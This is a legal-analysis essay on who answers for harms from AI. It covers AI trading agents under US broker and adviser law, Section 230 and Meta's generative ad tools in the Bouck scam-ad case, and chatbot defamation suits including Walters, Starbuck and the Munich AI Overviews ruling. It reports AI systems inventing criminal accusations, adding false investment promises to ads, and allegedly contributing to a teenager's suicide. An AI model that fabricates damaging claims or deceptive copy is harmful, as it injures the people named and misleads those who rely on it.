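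In one prompt, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a named share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. The customer has chosen the share, the amount and the trigger, much as the user of a crypto interface would. In another, the customer tells the agent to rebalance a portfolio so that two named shares make up 20% and 80% of it. The agent works out the trades, but the customer has decided the result. In a third, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The agent picks these investments, and it clearly exercises discretion if it also buys them without asking.

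The agent's status would then depend on what each customer types, but a company has to decide whether to register before it knows what customers will ask for. It would be sensible to classify the agent by what the company designs and permits it to do, rather than by each instruction.

Even an agent that followed only precise orders would have trouble meeting the staff's requirement for verifiable rules, because a language model can interpret the same sentence differently at different times, and no published rule fully predicts what it will do. Failing the staff's conditions would not automatically make the agent's developer a broker, however, because the statute determines who is a broker and the conditions only describe when the staff will not act against a company.

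Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) describes the statement as a functional test, under which a product looks more like a broker the more it "shapes, steers, or monetizes a transaction". The law firm notes that the staff left the status of some software unclear, including middleware and analytics tools that influence an order without transmitting it. Much of the software between an AI model and a brokerage account could fit that description.

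### Peirce's case against a broad definition

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce believes the agency has stretched the word "broker" much too far. In *Statement Regarding Neovest, Inc* (2021), Peirce dissented from the penalty against Neovest because its system carried information, including order messages, between customers and brokers. Peirce thought the penalty misapplied the definition, made the SEC's earlier guidance even more confusing, and would discourage new financial technology. In *Interfacing With Our Inner Demons* (2026), Peirce welcomed the staff's statement on crypto interfaces but called for a more permanent approach. Peirce argued that software providers do not become brokers merely because they display prices or format messages for users to approve.

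Supporters of a broader definition argue that customers lose protections when a company does not register. Registered brokers must hold minimum capital, protect customers' assets, keep records and supervise their business. ThinkAdvisor (2021) reported the SEC's position that year that Neovest had deprived its clients of such protections. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA (2026), criticized the staff statement in a June letter to the SEC. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Replace Crypto "User Interface" Staff Statement* summarizes SIFMA's complaint that the staff had departed from the long-standing definition of a broker and left the interfaces outside the SEC's oversight. SIFMA's members have a commercial interest in this because unregistered software can compete with them at lower cost. But SIFMA also asked for a formal rule with public comment, and Peirce wants public feedback on a future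 rule too.

Peirce seems right about Neovest. Its customers were mostly institutional investors and asset managers, who chose their own brokers and can usually protect their own interests. The case for registration is much stronger when software chooses investments for ordinary savers. Most of Peirce's argument is consistent with requiring registration there, because an agent that decides what to buy does more than display prices or format a message.

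### An order from prompt to purchase

Suppose a customer asks an agent to invest $500 in little-known suppliers to AI companies. The customer has already connected the agent to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services, and has opened and funded a separate account. The agent can read the customer's other accounts but can trade only in this one.

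The AI developer's model interprets the request, looks for companies and chooses one. The agent then uses Robinhood's connecting software to check how much money is available, get a price and confirm that the share can be traded. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* also lists a function that simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it. The customer can review the proposed trade or tell the agent in advance to trade without asking.

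The agent then sends the order. Robinhood Financial, a registered broker, provides the brokerage service. Its affiliate Robinhood Securities, also registered, clears the trade, which means completing the exchange of money and shares. The purchase appears in the customer's account history like any other.

Different mistakes involve different legal duties. The agent might read "$500" as 500 shares, choose a company about to go bankrupt, or act on a false news story. Robinhood might also get a poor price for an order that the agent placed correctly.

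### Best execution, supervision and suitability

Best execution is the easiest duty to assign. Under the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, a broker must use reasonable diligence to get a customer the most favourable price it can in the circumstances. This applies whether or not the broker recommended the trade, so Robinhood still owes the duty when an AI agent places the order. In 2020, Robinhood paid $65 million to settle SEC charges that included failing to meet it. But a broker can satisfy best execution even when the investment itself is a bad one.

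FINRA requires brokers to supervise their business and the people who work for them. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains that if a broker uses generative AI in its work, its supervision must cover that use, and it cannot blame the AI as a defence. But an agent that the customer brings from elsewhere is not the broker's employee and not obviously its tool. Robinhood must still supervise the brokerage service through which the agent's order passes, and whichever broker sends the order to an exchange must have controls to catch certain erroneous orders. Those controls might stop an absurdly large order, but they would not detect that an agent had misread a request for a few hundred dollars' worth of shares.

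The most important duty here is suitability, which requires a broker to make sure that an investment is right for the customer. For ordinary savers, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has largely replaced the older suitability rule. A broker that recommends a trade must have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the customer's best interest, considering its costs and risks, the alternatives and the customer's situation. The duty applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. Robinhood calls the agent's account "self-directed" and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours".

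Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* goes further and states that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents. It also disclaims responsibility for losses from their decisions. These terms cannot waive Robinhood's legal duties, because the Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with its rules. The terms matter mainly for the facts they describe. If Robinhood really does not recommend an agent's trades, it probably has no duty to check that they suit the customer.

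That is plausible when customers connect an agent they chose themselves, but less so for a newer version of the product, in which they pick a model inside Robinhood's app. Robinhood advertises that this agent "comes ready" to scan the market, review a portfolio and trade, and that customers can add specialized tools and data. The company still relies on the same disclaimer about third-party agents. But the SEC decides whether a communication is a recommendation partly by asking whether a customer would reasonably take it as a call to buy or sell, and how closely it is tailored to that customer. A suggestion based on the customer's own portfolio and displayed in their broker's app could easily qualify, even if another company built the underlying model.

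Robinhood also offers a more traditional automated service, Robinhood Strategies, through an affiliate that is a registered investment adviser. That adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty. Two Robinhood customers could therefore have software choose similar portfolios for them, but only the one using Strategies would clearly have someone answerable for whether the portfolio was suitable.

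### The developer as adviser

If a customer hired a person instead of an AI agent to run the account, Robinhood would still usually have no duty to check whether the trades were suitable, but the person would have that duty as an investment adviser. Whether AI creates an accountability gap therefore depends on whether the law also treats the agent's developer as an investment adviser.

The developer is probably not a broker under the traditional factors. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic generally charge a subscription or usage fee whether or not a trade happens, and they do not hold the customer's shares. The main counterargument is that the agent, unlike the wallet in *Coinbase*, sends orders and may also choose them. Debevoise warns that a developer or operator could count as a broker if it designs, operates or sells a tool to facilitate trades for others. That description fits a specialized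 trading agent better than a general assistant.

The argument that the developer is an adviser is stronger. A developer does not avoid the definition by providing advice through software. Companies that sell automated portfolio management, known as robo-advisers, typically register as investment advisers, and SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that they owe the usual fiduciary duties. Asking the customer to approve each trade doesn't avoid the definition either, because a human adviser who only makes recommendations is still an adviser. Approval does affect whether the agent has discretion, but customers may approve trades by habit, as recruiters may accept a hiring score.

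A developer would probably argue that it sells a general assistant and is not "in the business" of giving investment advice. But SEC staff guidance from 1987 treats people as being in that business if they present themselves as advisers, charge separately for advice, or give specific advice about securities on more than rare occasions. Popular chatbots may well meet the last test, so an AI company might, surprisingly, have to register because its users often ask about shares. In medical device law, by contrast, a general purpose helps keep a chatbot outside the definition. A regulator would probably prefer to start with developers that promote their agents for investing.

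Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, list other possible advisers, including the platform that deploys the system and a firm that licenses it to customers. They think the SEC may decide who counts as the adviser case by case through enforcement, and that the litigation could last years.

European regulators have dealt with a similar problem by asking whether the client acts on each trade. Some services automatically copy another trader's decisions into a client's account. In 2012 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, treated these services as portfolio management, which requires authorization, when the client did not need to act. By analogy, a European customer who switched off trade approvals might move the service into a more strictly regulated category.

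Classifying an AI developer as an investment adviser would give its US customers only a limited right to sue. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Advisers Act only to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid under it. A customer who paid $20 a month for an AI subscription and lost $5,000 on the agent's trades over six months could therefore recover at most $120 under the Act. The SEC could still punish the developer, and the customer could try other claims such as negligence. Customers can also take complaints against registered brokers to FINRA arbitration, but this doesn't ordinarily cover an AI developer that is not a FINRA member.

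Fraud and market manipulation raise another difficulty because many of these offences require intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade with it. The Husch Blackwell lawyers note that it is unclear who has that intent if an agent places and withdraws orders on its own logic. A customer who told the agent to spoof would clearly have it. But if the customer asked only for profit and the developer did not foresee the tactic, nobody may have meant to deceive the market, although a human trader who did the same thing would be liable.

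### The lawmakers' letter and the regulators' position

On June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats, including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins about these products. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent reduces the broker's obligations. They also asked about false information, customers' data and the possibility that agents built on similar models would all trade the same way. The lawmakers thought the brokers' disclaimers had made it unclear who was responsible, and they requested answers by July 31. The SEC does not appear to have published a reply.

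They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposed rule on conflicts of interest in predictive software. The SEC withdrew that proposal in 2025. It applied only to brokers and investment advisers, so reviving it would not cover a developer that was neither.

Shortly before Robinhood's launch, Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". That clearly covers a broker that uses AI to make recommendations. It is less clear that a broker "deploys" an agent that its customer brings, even if the broker built the connection. Atkins also suggested reconsidering how the broker definition applies to software, but he was speaking about blockchain markets. He warned against forcing new technology into existing regulatory categories.

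Almazora (2026), in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reported that SEC examiners would look at "super intelligence threats" and at brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reminds member firms that existing rules are meant to be technology neutral, but creates no new requirements or interpretations. It discusses how firms use agents but leaves open what firms owe customers who bring their own agents.

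FINRA's oversight report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026, treats AI agents as an emerging risk. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA suggested that firms log agents' activity in detail, make clear who can shut agents down, and keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems.

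This advice seems to be about firms' own agents. If so, a broker could follow it by keeping its own agents away from trading systems and still let customers' agents place orders through a connection the broker built. The distinction makes some sense, because a fault in a broker's own agent could affect every customer, whereas a customer's agent can lose only the money in one account. But if thousands of customers use the same few models, a single fault could affect many accounts at once.

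## Meta's AI-written advertisements and immunity for publishers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects the companies it covers, unlike the definitions of broker and investment adviser. Generative AI makes it harder to tell when a company qualifies for that protection, because a platform's own software can now write part of what its users publish.

### Three elements and the word "another"

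Section 230 protects anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website or an app. It blocks claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post, but not Meta, which owns Facebook, for publishing it.

The third element is the hardest to apply to AI. The Act defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of online information. The words "in part" mean that a single sentence can have two providers. If a user supplies an idea and the platform's own software puts it into words, the platform may be one of the providers.

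In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses the protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The defendant, a flat-sharing site, had required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court said a site keeps the protection if it only corrects a user's spelling or trims a post.

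### Eighty-six versions of one advertisement

Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show Savita Subramanian, who heads US equity strategy at Bank of America, promoting free share tips and daily returns of 30% to 40%. People who responded were led into WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers urged them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a penny stock. The price rose from $5.32 on January 21, 2025 to $7.90 on January 29, while the fraudsters' associates sold from a secret holding of 240 million shares. The next day the market learned of the holding, and the price fell to 15 cents.

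In the proposed class action *Bouck v. Meta*, investors allege losses of more than $300 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026).

Their case rests on three tools that Meta offers advertisers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes an earlier ruling that describes them. Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will work best. Dynamic Creative combines pictures, text and other components in new ways. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new versions of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group. The complaint alleges that the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring Subramanian.

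On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because, if the allegations were true, Meta had generated some of the false statements itself. He cited a test in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement offering 10% weekly returns. The tool added lines the journalist had not written, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration but said that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

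Section 230 is a defence that Meta has to prove, so at this stage the investors only needed to allege facts that put it in dispute. The Reuters test shows what the tool can write, but not what it wrote in the advertisements these investors saw. If the evidence showed that the tool had only changed backgrounds and added buttons, Meta could still argue that the scammers alone supplied the false endorsement. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the ruling made no factual findings and does not bind other courts.

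### Beating the immunity and losing the case

A company that loses the immunity is liable only if the plaintiff proves every part of an ordinary legal claim. Seeborg dismissed the investors' contract claims in March because Meta did not promise in its terms of service to do anything specific about scams. He also dismissed a claim that Meta had discriminated by aiming advertisements at people of particular races or national origins. The claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud survived.

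Aiding and abetting requires knowledge of the fraud. Seeborg considered the advertisements so "facially ridiculous" that a jury could infer that Meta, having reviewed them, knew they were fraudulent. Meta replied that it relies heavily on automated review. Seeborg found this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software and could not then plead ignorance.

Two law professors have criticized this reasoning. Rebecca Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), argues that it treats general awareness of scams as knowledge of a particular one, and penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of none. She adds that if the advertisements were obviously absurd, it is harder for the investors to show that anyone reasonably relied on them. Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge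 dealt superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something.

The critics have a point, since a program can approve an advertisement without any person knowing about it. But if automated review could never give a company knowledge, any intermediary could avoid this kind of liability by removing people from the process. Negligence seems a better fit because it depends on what Meta should have noticed. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts, however, that the negligence claim should have survived, because California generally does not allow people to recover purely financial losses in negligence, even from a defendant with whom they have no contract.

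No court will decide these points in the investors' original *Bouck* suit. Meta asked for dismissal again, this time under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). Congress passed SLUSA to stop lawyers from using state law to avoid stricter federal rules for securities class actions. The act bars large state-law class actions that allege misrepresentation "in connection with" buying or selling nationally traded securities.

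The investors argued that the advertisements never mentioned the shares. Seeborg held on June 11, 2026 that this did not matter, because the fake endorsements had made a significant difference to the investors' decision to buy. He thought they were trying to "have it both ways", because SLUSA barred the class action if the advertisements led them to buy the shares, and the claims failed if the advertisements did not.

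The investors may sue again under federal securities law, but Goldman suspects they won't because the requirements for a complaint are demanding. Private investors cannot sue a company merely for aiding a federal securities fraud, although the SEC can, so the investors might have to show that Meta "made" the false statements. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court defined the maker of a statement as whoever has ultimate authority over it. The advertiser could have that authority even if Meta's software wrote the words.

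A second judge dismissed two similar cases against Meta under SLUSA on July 17, and the investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

This outcome leaves the investors without a class action against Meta, but AI did not cause that. SLUSA would also bar the lawsuit if Meta's employees had written the advertisements. Generative AI left Meta more exposed to liability, since Section 230 would probably have protected it if the scammers had written every word.

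### Promoting an advertisement and helping to write it

On the day he let *Bouck* proceed, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used to promote Chinese penny stocks. They argued that Meta developed the content of the advertisements by delivering them with machine-learning systems that maximize their reach.

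Seeborg disagreed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), he wrote that the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements, and that Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own". He allowed the plaintiffs to file an amended complaint.

The two rulings differ because the complaints made different allegations, not because anyone had proved that Meta behaved differently. The *Suddeth* complaint alleged that scammers had uploaded the false material, and did not allege that Meta's AI helped to create it. It also alleged that the full facts were in Meta's "exclusive possession". Plaintiffs in this position may not know whether a platform's AI wrote part of an advertisement, but if they don't allege that it did, their case can be dismissed before they are able to find out.

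In *Bouck*, Seeborg had relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which a prominent businessman sued over advertisements that used his identity to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools determined how the finished advertisements looked. Judge P. Casey Pitts held that Meta's role was in factual dispute and let the case continue.

As Seeborg read it, *Forrest* treated even optimizing an advertisement's appearance as a sufficient contribution. That position seems harder to defend than his own ruling about generated text. In *Bouck* he accepted that a service may structure information that users provide. Choosing the best order for an advertiser's own pictures looks a lot like structuring, while generating a new promise of steady income does not.

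### From hosting to generating

Courts have the least difficulty applying Section 230 to hosting. In September 2026 a California federal judge held that it barred claims that Google had advertised its Play Store as safe while allowing crypto-scam apps, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Hosting content made with AI does not necessarily change this. Lawfare distinguishes an AI-made image that a user posts, which is still the user's content, from an answer that the platform's own AI writes.

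AI moderation is also protected, at least in the one ruling that Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) discusses. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge in the same California court held that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate content, and found no authority for the opposite view. This makes sense because removing a post does not add anything unlawful to it.

Whether Section 230 protects ranking depends on the circuit. The Second Circuit protected Facebook's algorithmic suggestions of Hamas content in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), and the Ninth Circuit protected a website's group recommendations in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* the same year. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover an algorithm that recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, reasoning that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression.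 Under that reasoning, a court in Pennsylvania might have decided *Suddeth* differently.

The law on summarizing is much less settled. Crowell & Moring thinks a platform that condenses users' reviews into a summary may be creating new content, but says US courts have yet to decide this. The closest US ruling may be *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), covered in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. LiveRamp allegedly compiled people's online and offline activities into profiles for sale, and the judge treated it as a provider of those profiles even though much of the data came from elsewhere.

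The Regional Court of Munich, applying different law, has considered AI summaries directly. It temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the summaries had connected two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, though none of the linked sources did so. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. A summary that accurately repeated a false review would be a harder case, because the falsehood would have come from the reviewer.

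Under *Forrest* and *Bouck*, immunity for AI rewriting of a user's text depends on what the AI adds. If an advertiser falsely promises 10% weekly returns and the software only fixes the grammar, the false claim is still the advertiser's, but if the software adds that the returns come from a "proven system", it has introduced a new false claim. AI contributes even more when it generates text from scratch, because the user may supply only a question.

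### Whether a chatbot's answer comes from someone else

Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not protect chatbot output. He told the Washington Post in 2023 that the law protects a service only if it did not help create the content, so if ChatGPT creates something illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) also quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who argues that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partly creators. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that chatbots would fall outside the protection, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, though neither his remark nor Cox's interview binds a court.

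AI companies could argue that a chatbot only remixes other people's text at a user's request. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail when a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have encountered.

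The stronger argument for protection rests on the user's role in creating the output. Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators. Miers otherwise favours liability but finds it hard to justify when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them.

But co-creation does not fit easily into the existing immunity. A company that is responsible "in part" for a statement is an information content provider, whatever the user contributed. The user's role helps the company much more if the user supplied the part that made the statement unlawful, for example by pasting in a defamatory paragraph and asking for a translation. If the user asks an innocent question and the chatbot makes up a criminal accusation, the unlawful part did not come from the user. Miers thinks generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

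Brown raises the possibility that the chatbot itself might be the "other" provider. Volokh has warned that immunity for libellous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse" for the person it defamed. The user might have done nothing wrong, and nobody can sue a program. That would leave an accountability gap, because a newspaper that printed the same false statement could be liable.

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity, but it did not become law. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because responsibility will vary with the product, its safeguards and the user's behaviour, and because the legal risk could deter smaller companies. The bill was also broader than the argument about authorship requires, because it would have covered claims involving a service's use of generative AI even if the service used it only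 to rank posts.

Lawsuits over images from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, may produce a ruling on Section 230 immunity. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) identifies their case as a possible test of Section 230. In another proposed class action, the parties were still arguing over whether to move the case to Texas (KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

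xAI has also failed twice to suspend a Minnesota law against AI tools that make nude images of real people. The reasons quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) concern the public interest and xAI's delay in suing, so they offer little guidance on who creates a generated image.

Even if these companies lose the immunity, they can still contest the underlying claims, such as defamation or defective design. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for example, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

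Appeals court rulings on Section 230 may now come later. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, a Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than a right to avoid being sued. A company therefore cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects the defence. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will have to fight long and expensive cases. Techdirt argues that early dismissal was the law's main benefit.

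The ruling gives plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks in a case like *Bouck*, where the company loses at the first stage. It also affects which disputes reach the Ninth Circuit first. A plaintiff can appeal after a final dismissal, so the court may hear more cases about a platform's AI that only promoted someone else's words before it hears one about an AI that wrote them.

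## Chatbot falsehoods and harms: publisher, speaker or product maker

When a chatbot makes up an accusation about someone and Section 230 does not protect the company behind it, the usual claim is defamation. The plaintiff generally has to show that the company communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone other than the plaintiff (called "publication"), that the company was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Some states presume harm for the worst accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime.

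The degree of fault required depends on who is suing. Private individuals usually have to prove negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts call this "actual malice", though it has little to do with spite.

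Defamation law does not cover every harm a chatbot's words can cause. Families who blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide have mostly sued under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods.

### Fault when nobody chose the words

Someone suing a newspaper can question the reporter and the editor about what they knew. When the defendant is an organization, a public figure must ultimately prove that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, as Judge Meghan Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). A chatbot writes its answer for one user in a few seconds, and normally no employee reads it first, so nobody at the company can have known that it was false.

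Plaintiffs therefore look for fault in decisions that people did make, such as releasing a system they knew would sometimes invent facts, or failing to act after someone reported an error. A Georgia court has rejected the argument about release. The argument about ignored reports has had more success, though only at an early stage.

### A journalist who didn't believe the answer

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a group both men had ties to. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal. After more prompts, it produced a summary that falsely stated that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

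Riehl had good reason to doubt this. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, he had read OpenAI's warnings, and he was using a version whose information predated the lawsuit. Within about 90 minutes he established that the claim was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. Goldman quotes her reasons at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as stating "actual facts" without checking it. She also held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

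On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make things up. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company was, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

She also treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not call anyone to contradict this. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, and presumed damages would have required actual malice.

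Goldman thinks the case is so weak that it offers only limited lessons, which seems right. The false claim reached one sceptical reader and did Walters no harm, so the result does not show an accountability gap. A newspaper intern who gave an editor the same false summary, with the same warnings, might well have escaped liability too.

The weight that Cason gave to OpenAI's warnings could matter more in a stronger case. The American Enterprise Institute has defended the outcome, arguing that it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' problems. But a general warning doesn't tell the reader which sentence is false, and people use chatbots largely because the answers are usually good enough to rely on. A newspaper probably wouldn't avoid liability by printing "may contain errors" at the top of every page. Goldman observes that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a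 claim, there is little point in bringing these lawsuits.

The other is the comparison with industry practice. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the standard by which a court would judge it. A future plaintiff could respond by calling an expert to identify an easy precaution OpenAI didn't take, such as refusing to summarize a document that the software has failed to open.

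### Lost customers and reported errors

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has a much stronger claim to have suffered a loss. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the contractor's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers allegedly explained that they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company alleges that Google's AI Overview cited sources for the claim, none of which contained it.

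Wolf River and four of its officers sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google then moved the case to federal court. If the allegations are true, readers believed the statement and acted on it, and the company can quantify the damage. Wolf River may also have to prove only negligence, if the court treats it as a private business rather than a public figure. It would still need evidence of what a careful company in Google's position would have done, which Walters lacked.

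Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has brought two cases. He sued Meta in 2025 over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. They settled the same year, with Starbuck agreeing to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on liability.

His case against Google is ongoing. He alleges that he told Google in December 2023, in posts that tagged its executives, that its Bard chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee corresponded with him but could not fix the problem. He then wrote to the company in July and August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The 22 statements in his complaint all came later, between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not argue that any of them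 are true.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She took the allegations as true and applied Delaware's lenient test, under which a claim survives if success is possible, rather than plausible as federal courts require. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished the case. In *Walters*, Cason ruled after seeing evidence about who read the answer and what warnings they saw. In Delaware, the complaint mentioned no warnings and Google had not proved which ones users saw, so Adams left the issue for later. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to prove that a reader believed the statement. Finally, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the error in advance, whereas Starbuck says he reported the problem repeatedly.

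Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He relies on answers from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the bias theory sensational but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. That may be correct under a test of bare possibility, but the answers deserve little weight as evidence. A chatbot can generate false claims about its own design as easily as about a person's criminal record, and it ordinarily has no access to other users' conversations.

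The letters are more promising, though Adams had not seen them either. Starbuck must eventually prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the AI's output knew about the falsehoods or were reckless about them. If his letters listed particular accusations and the software kept repeating them, that would be fairly strong evidence. If the software generated new ones each time, Google could argue that it knew only that its software was unreliable about Starbuck.

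Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. One crude fix is to block a person's name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when asked about a few named people, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. Blocking a name also removes true information, so it isn't a good general solution, but the existence of this option weakens any argument that a company can do nothing after a warning.

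### A German court and Google's own words

Much of this difficulty did not arise in the Munich ruling on AI Overviews because the publishers sought an order to stop the statements. German law generally allows such an order without proof of fault. Fault matters mainly when a claimant seeks damages.

The dispute began with searches for a publisher's name and the word "scam". Google's summary answered "Yes" and described the company as "known for dubious business practices", according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. It also listed the features of the supposed scam. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first* reports that a search in February 2026 produced a similar answer after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning. The court found that the software had combined material from several websites and arranged it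 under themes that appeared in none of them.

On May 28, 2026, the court held Google directly liable, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order (PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor in Deutsche Welle, the judges rejected this argument because the summary was "a self-contained statement" that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. Cason had reached the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT's warnings, but on quite different facts, since Riehl had seen the warnings and disbelieved the answer.

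The Munich order is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. An American plaintiff could not easily copy the strategy, because the constitutional rule against censoring speech in advance makes US courts very reluctant to ban a statement before a final ruling that it is defamatory.

### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For ten months he had talked to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters include fictional people, and he had come to feel he was in love with one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google. She could not have sued for defamation, because the chatbots had not made false statements about anyone.

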